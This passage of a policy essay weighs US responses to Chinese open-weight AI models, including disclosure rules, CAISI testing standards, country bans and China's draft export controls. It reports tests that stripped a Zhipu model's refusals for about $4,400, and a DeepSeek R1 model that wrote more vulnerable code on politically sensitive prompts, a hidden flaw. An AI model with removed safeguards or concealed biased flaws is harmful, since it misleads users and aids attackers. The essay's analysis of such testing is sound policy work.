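The comparison with Huawei fits hidden derivatives better. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot AI, which became public only after an outside developer identified it. Until then, customers who didn't know about the base model couldn't weigh its safety. The committees therefore want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would also have helped many Log4j users.

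The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, requiring companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use without a ban, according to The Jerusalem Post. Disclosure would help customers who object to Chinese models, but they couldn't tell from a model's country alone how well it resists hijacking.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, calls for testing first. It argues that an immediate ban would fail because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to companies and allied governments.

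Under this proposal, CAISI would test Chinese models regularly and publish the results, with a budget of about $60 million a year. The government would then work with developers to set standards, voluntary at first, for jailbreaking, hijacking, hidden backdoors and political bias. Cloud companies might adopt the standards to satisfy customers, and federal buyers could later make them a condition of contracts. The Commerce Department could also use its existing powers to stop American firms from hosting models that fail.

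Cloud companies would then act as gatekeepers, as browser makers did with SHA-1, but so far they have said little about testing Chinese models. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves evaluation to the customer. Customers may therefore be wrong to assume that a large host has checked its models.

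Standards of this kind would protect a company using the approved model better than they would protect third parties. Bot Mutiny reports the House committees' account of tests in which testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. An attacker could do the same to any approved open-weight model and keep the altered copy. A hijacking standard would still benefit a company that leaves its own copy unaltered.

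The article also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. This seems too confident for jailbreaking and hijacking, given the good results for Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2. A strict jailbreaking standard would also exclude Llama 3.3, which did slightly worse than DeepSeek R1 in one set of tests. A political bias standard that measured alignment with the Chinese government could still exclude Chinese models, however secure they were.

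### Safety policy, trade policy or protection

Supporters of restrictions argue that buyers won't protect themselves or anyone else. The cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. The surveys above are consistent with a weaker claim, that companies care about their own data but pay less attention to other security and safety issues.

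The House chairmen also cite an attack on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to the public reports they rely on, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But barring South Korean companies from using DeepSeek wouldn't have stopped the attacker, who could have run the model anywhere.

The best argument for judging models by country is that tests may miss deliberate or hidden flaws. Just Security cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Few buyers would have thought to test for that link. The Commerce Department used similar reasoning in 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It objected that Russian law could compel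 Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, however well the software worked.

Chinese critics see the American investigation into the use of Chinese AI as trade policy. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts describe it as an attempt to slow the adoption of Chinese models and warn that it would raise American companies' costs. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but the American proposals have openly commercial aims. The House report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and a Just Security article calls for the US to "degrade China's AI developers". As with Edison, a commercial motive doesn't mean the danger isn't real.

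A third group worries that restrictions protect the largest American AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed developers can follow licensing and liability rules more easily because they control who uses their models. It also argues that if open models fall behind, everyone else will have to rent AI from a few firms. The article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for licensing and export controls on advanced models. It accepts outside testing before release, but argues that any restriction should require evidence of serious harm.

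That evidence has grown stronger since August 2025, when the article claimed that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". In September 2026, according to the House report, an American AI developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The developer competes with Zhipu, but NIST also judged the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. These findings weaken the case for waiting, though they don't address the worry about dependence on a few companies. Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends their use.

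The incentives a rule creates are easier to judge than the motives behind it. If a host may offer any model that passes a hijacking test, Alibaba has a reason to make Qwen harder to hijack, but if the rule excludes Qwen because it is Chinese, improving it gains Alibaba nothing in that market. A ban by country could still make users safer, but only if the replacement models are safer than the banned ones.

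### China's draft export controls

China could also restrict the supply of its own models. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies would need a licence.

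According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export rules cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites or hosted services. The 2025 restrictions on DeepSeek were almost the opposite, since they mostly applied to the app and not the weights. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so people could keep using the versions of Qwen they have. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

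The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons, citing systems that can write malicious software by themselves. It also called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Many buyers may disagree. In Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*, Shekar Ayyar, who runs the networking company Arrcus, warns that Western users could lose access to Chinese models as they did to Huawei's technology.

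The consultation closed on 15 November. The effect on open-weight models depends on how China applies the final rules. If it held back only the most capable models, small versions of Qwen could remain the default for everyday work. If it delayed new releases more widely, developers would have to choose between ageing Qwen models and newer ones from elsewhere. Such a delay could also hold up safety fixes, because a corrected version of a flawed model is a new release and might need a licence, while the flawed version stayed available.
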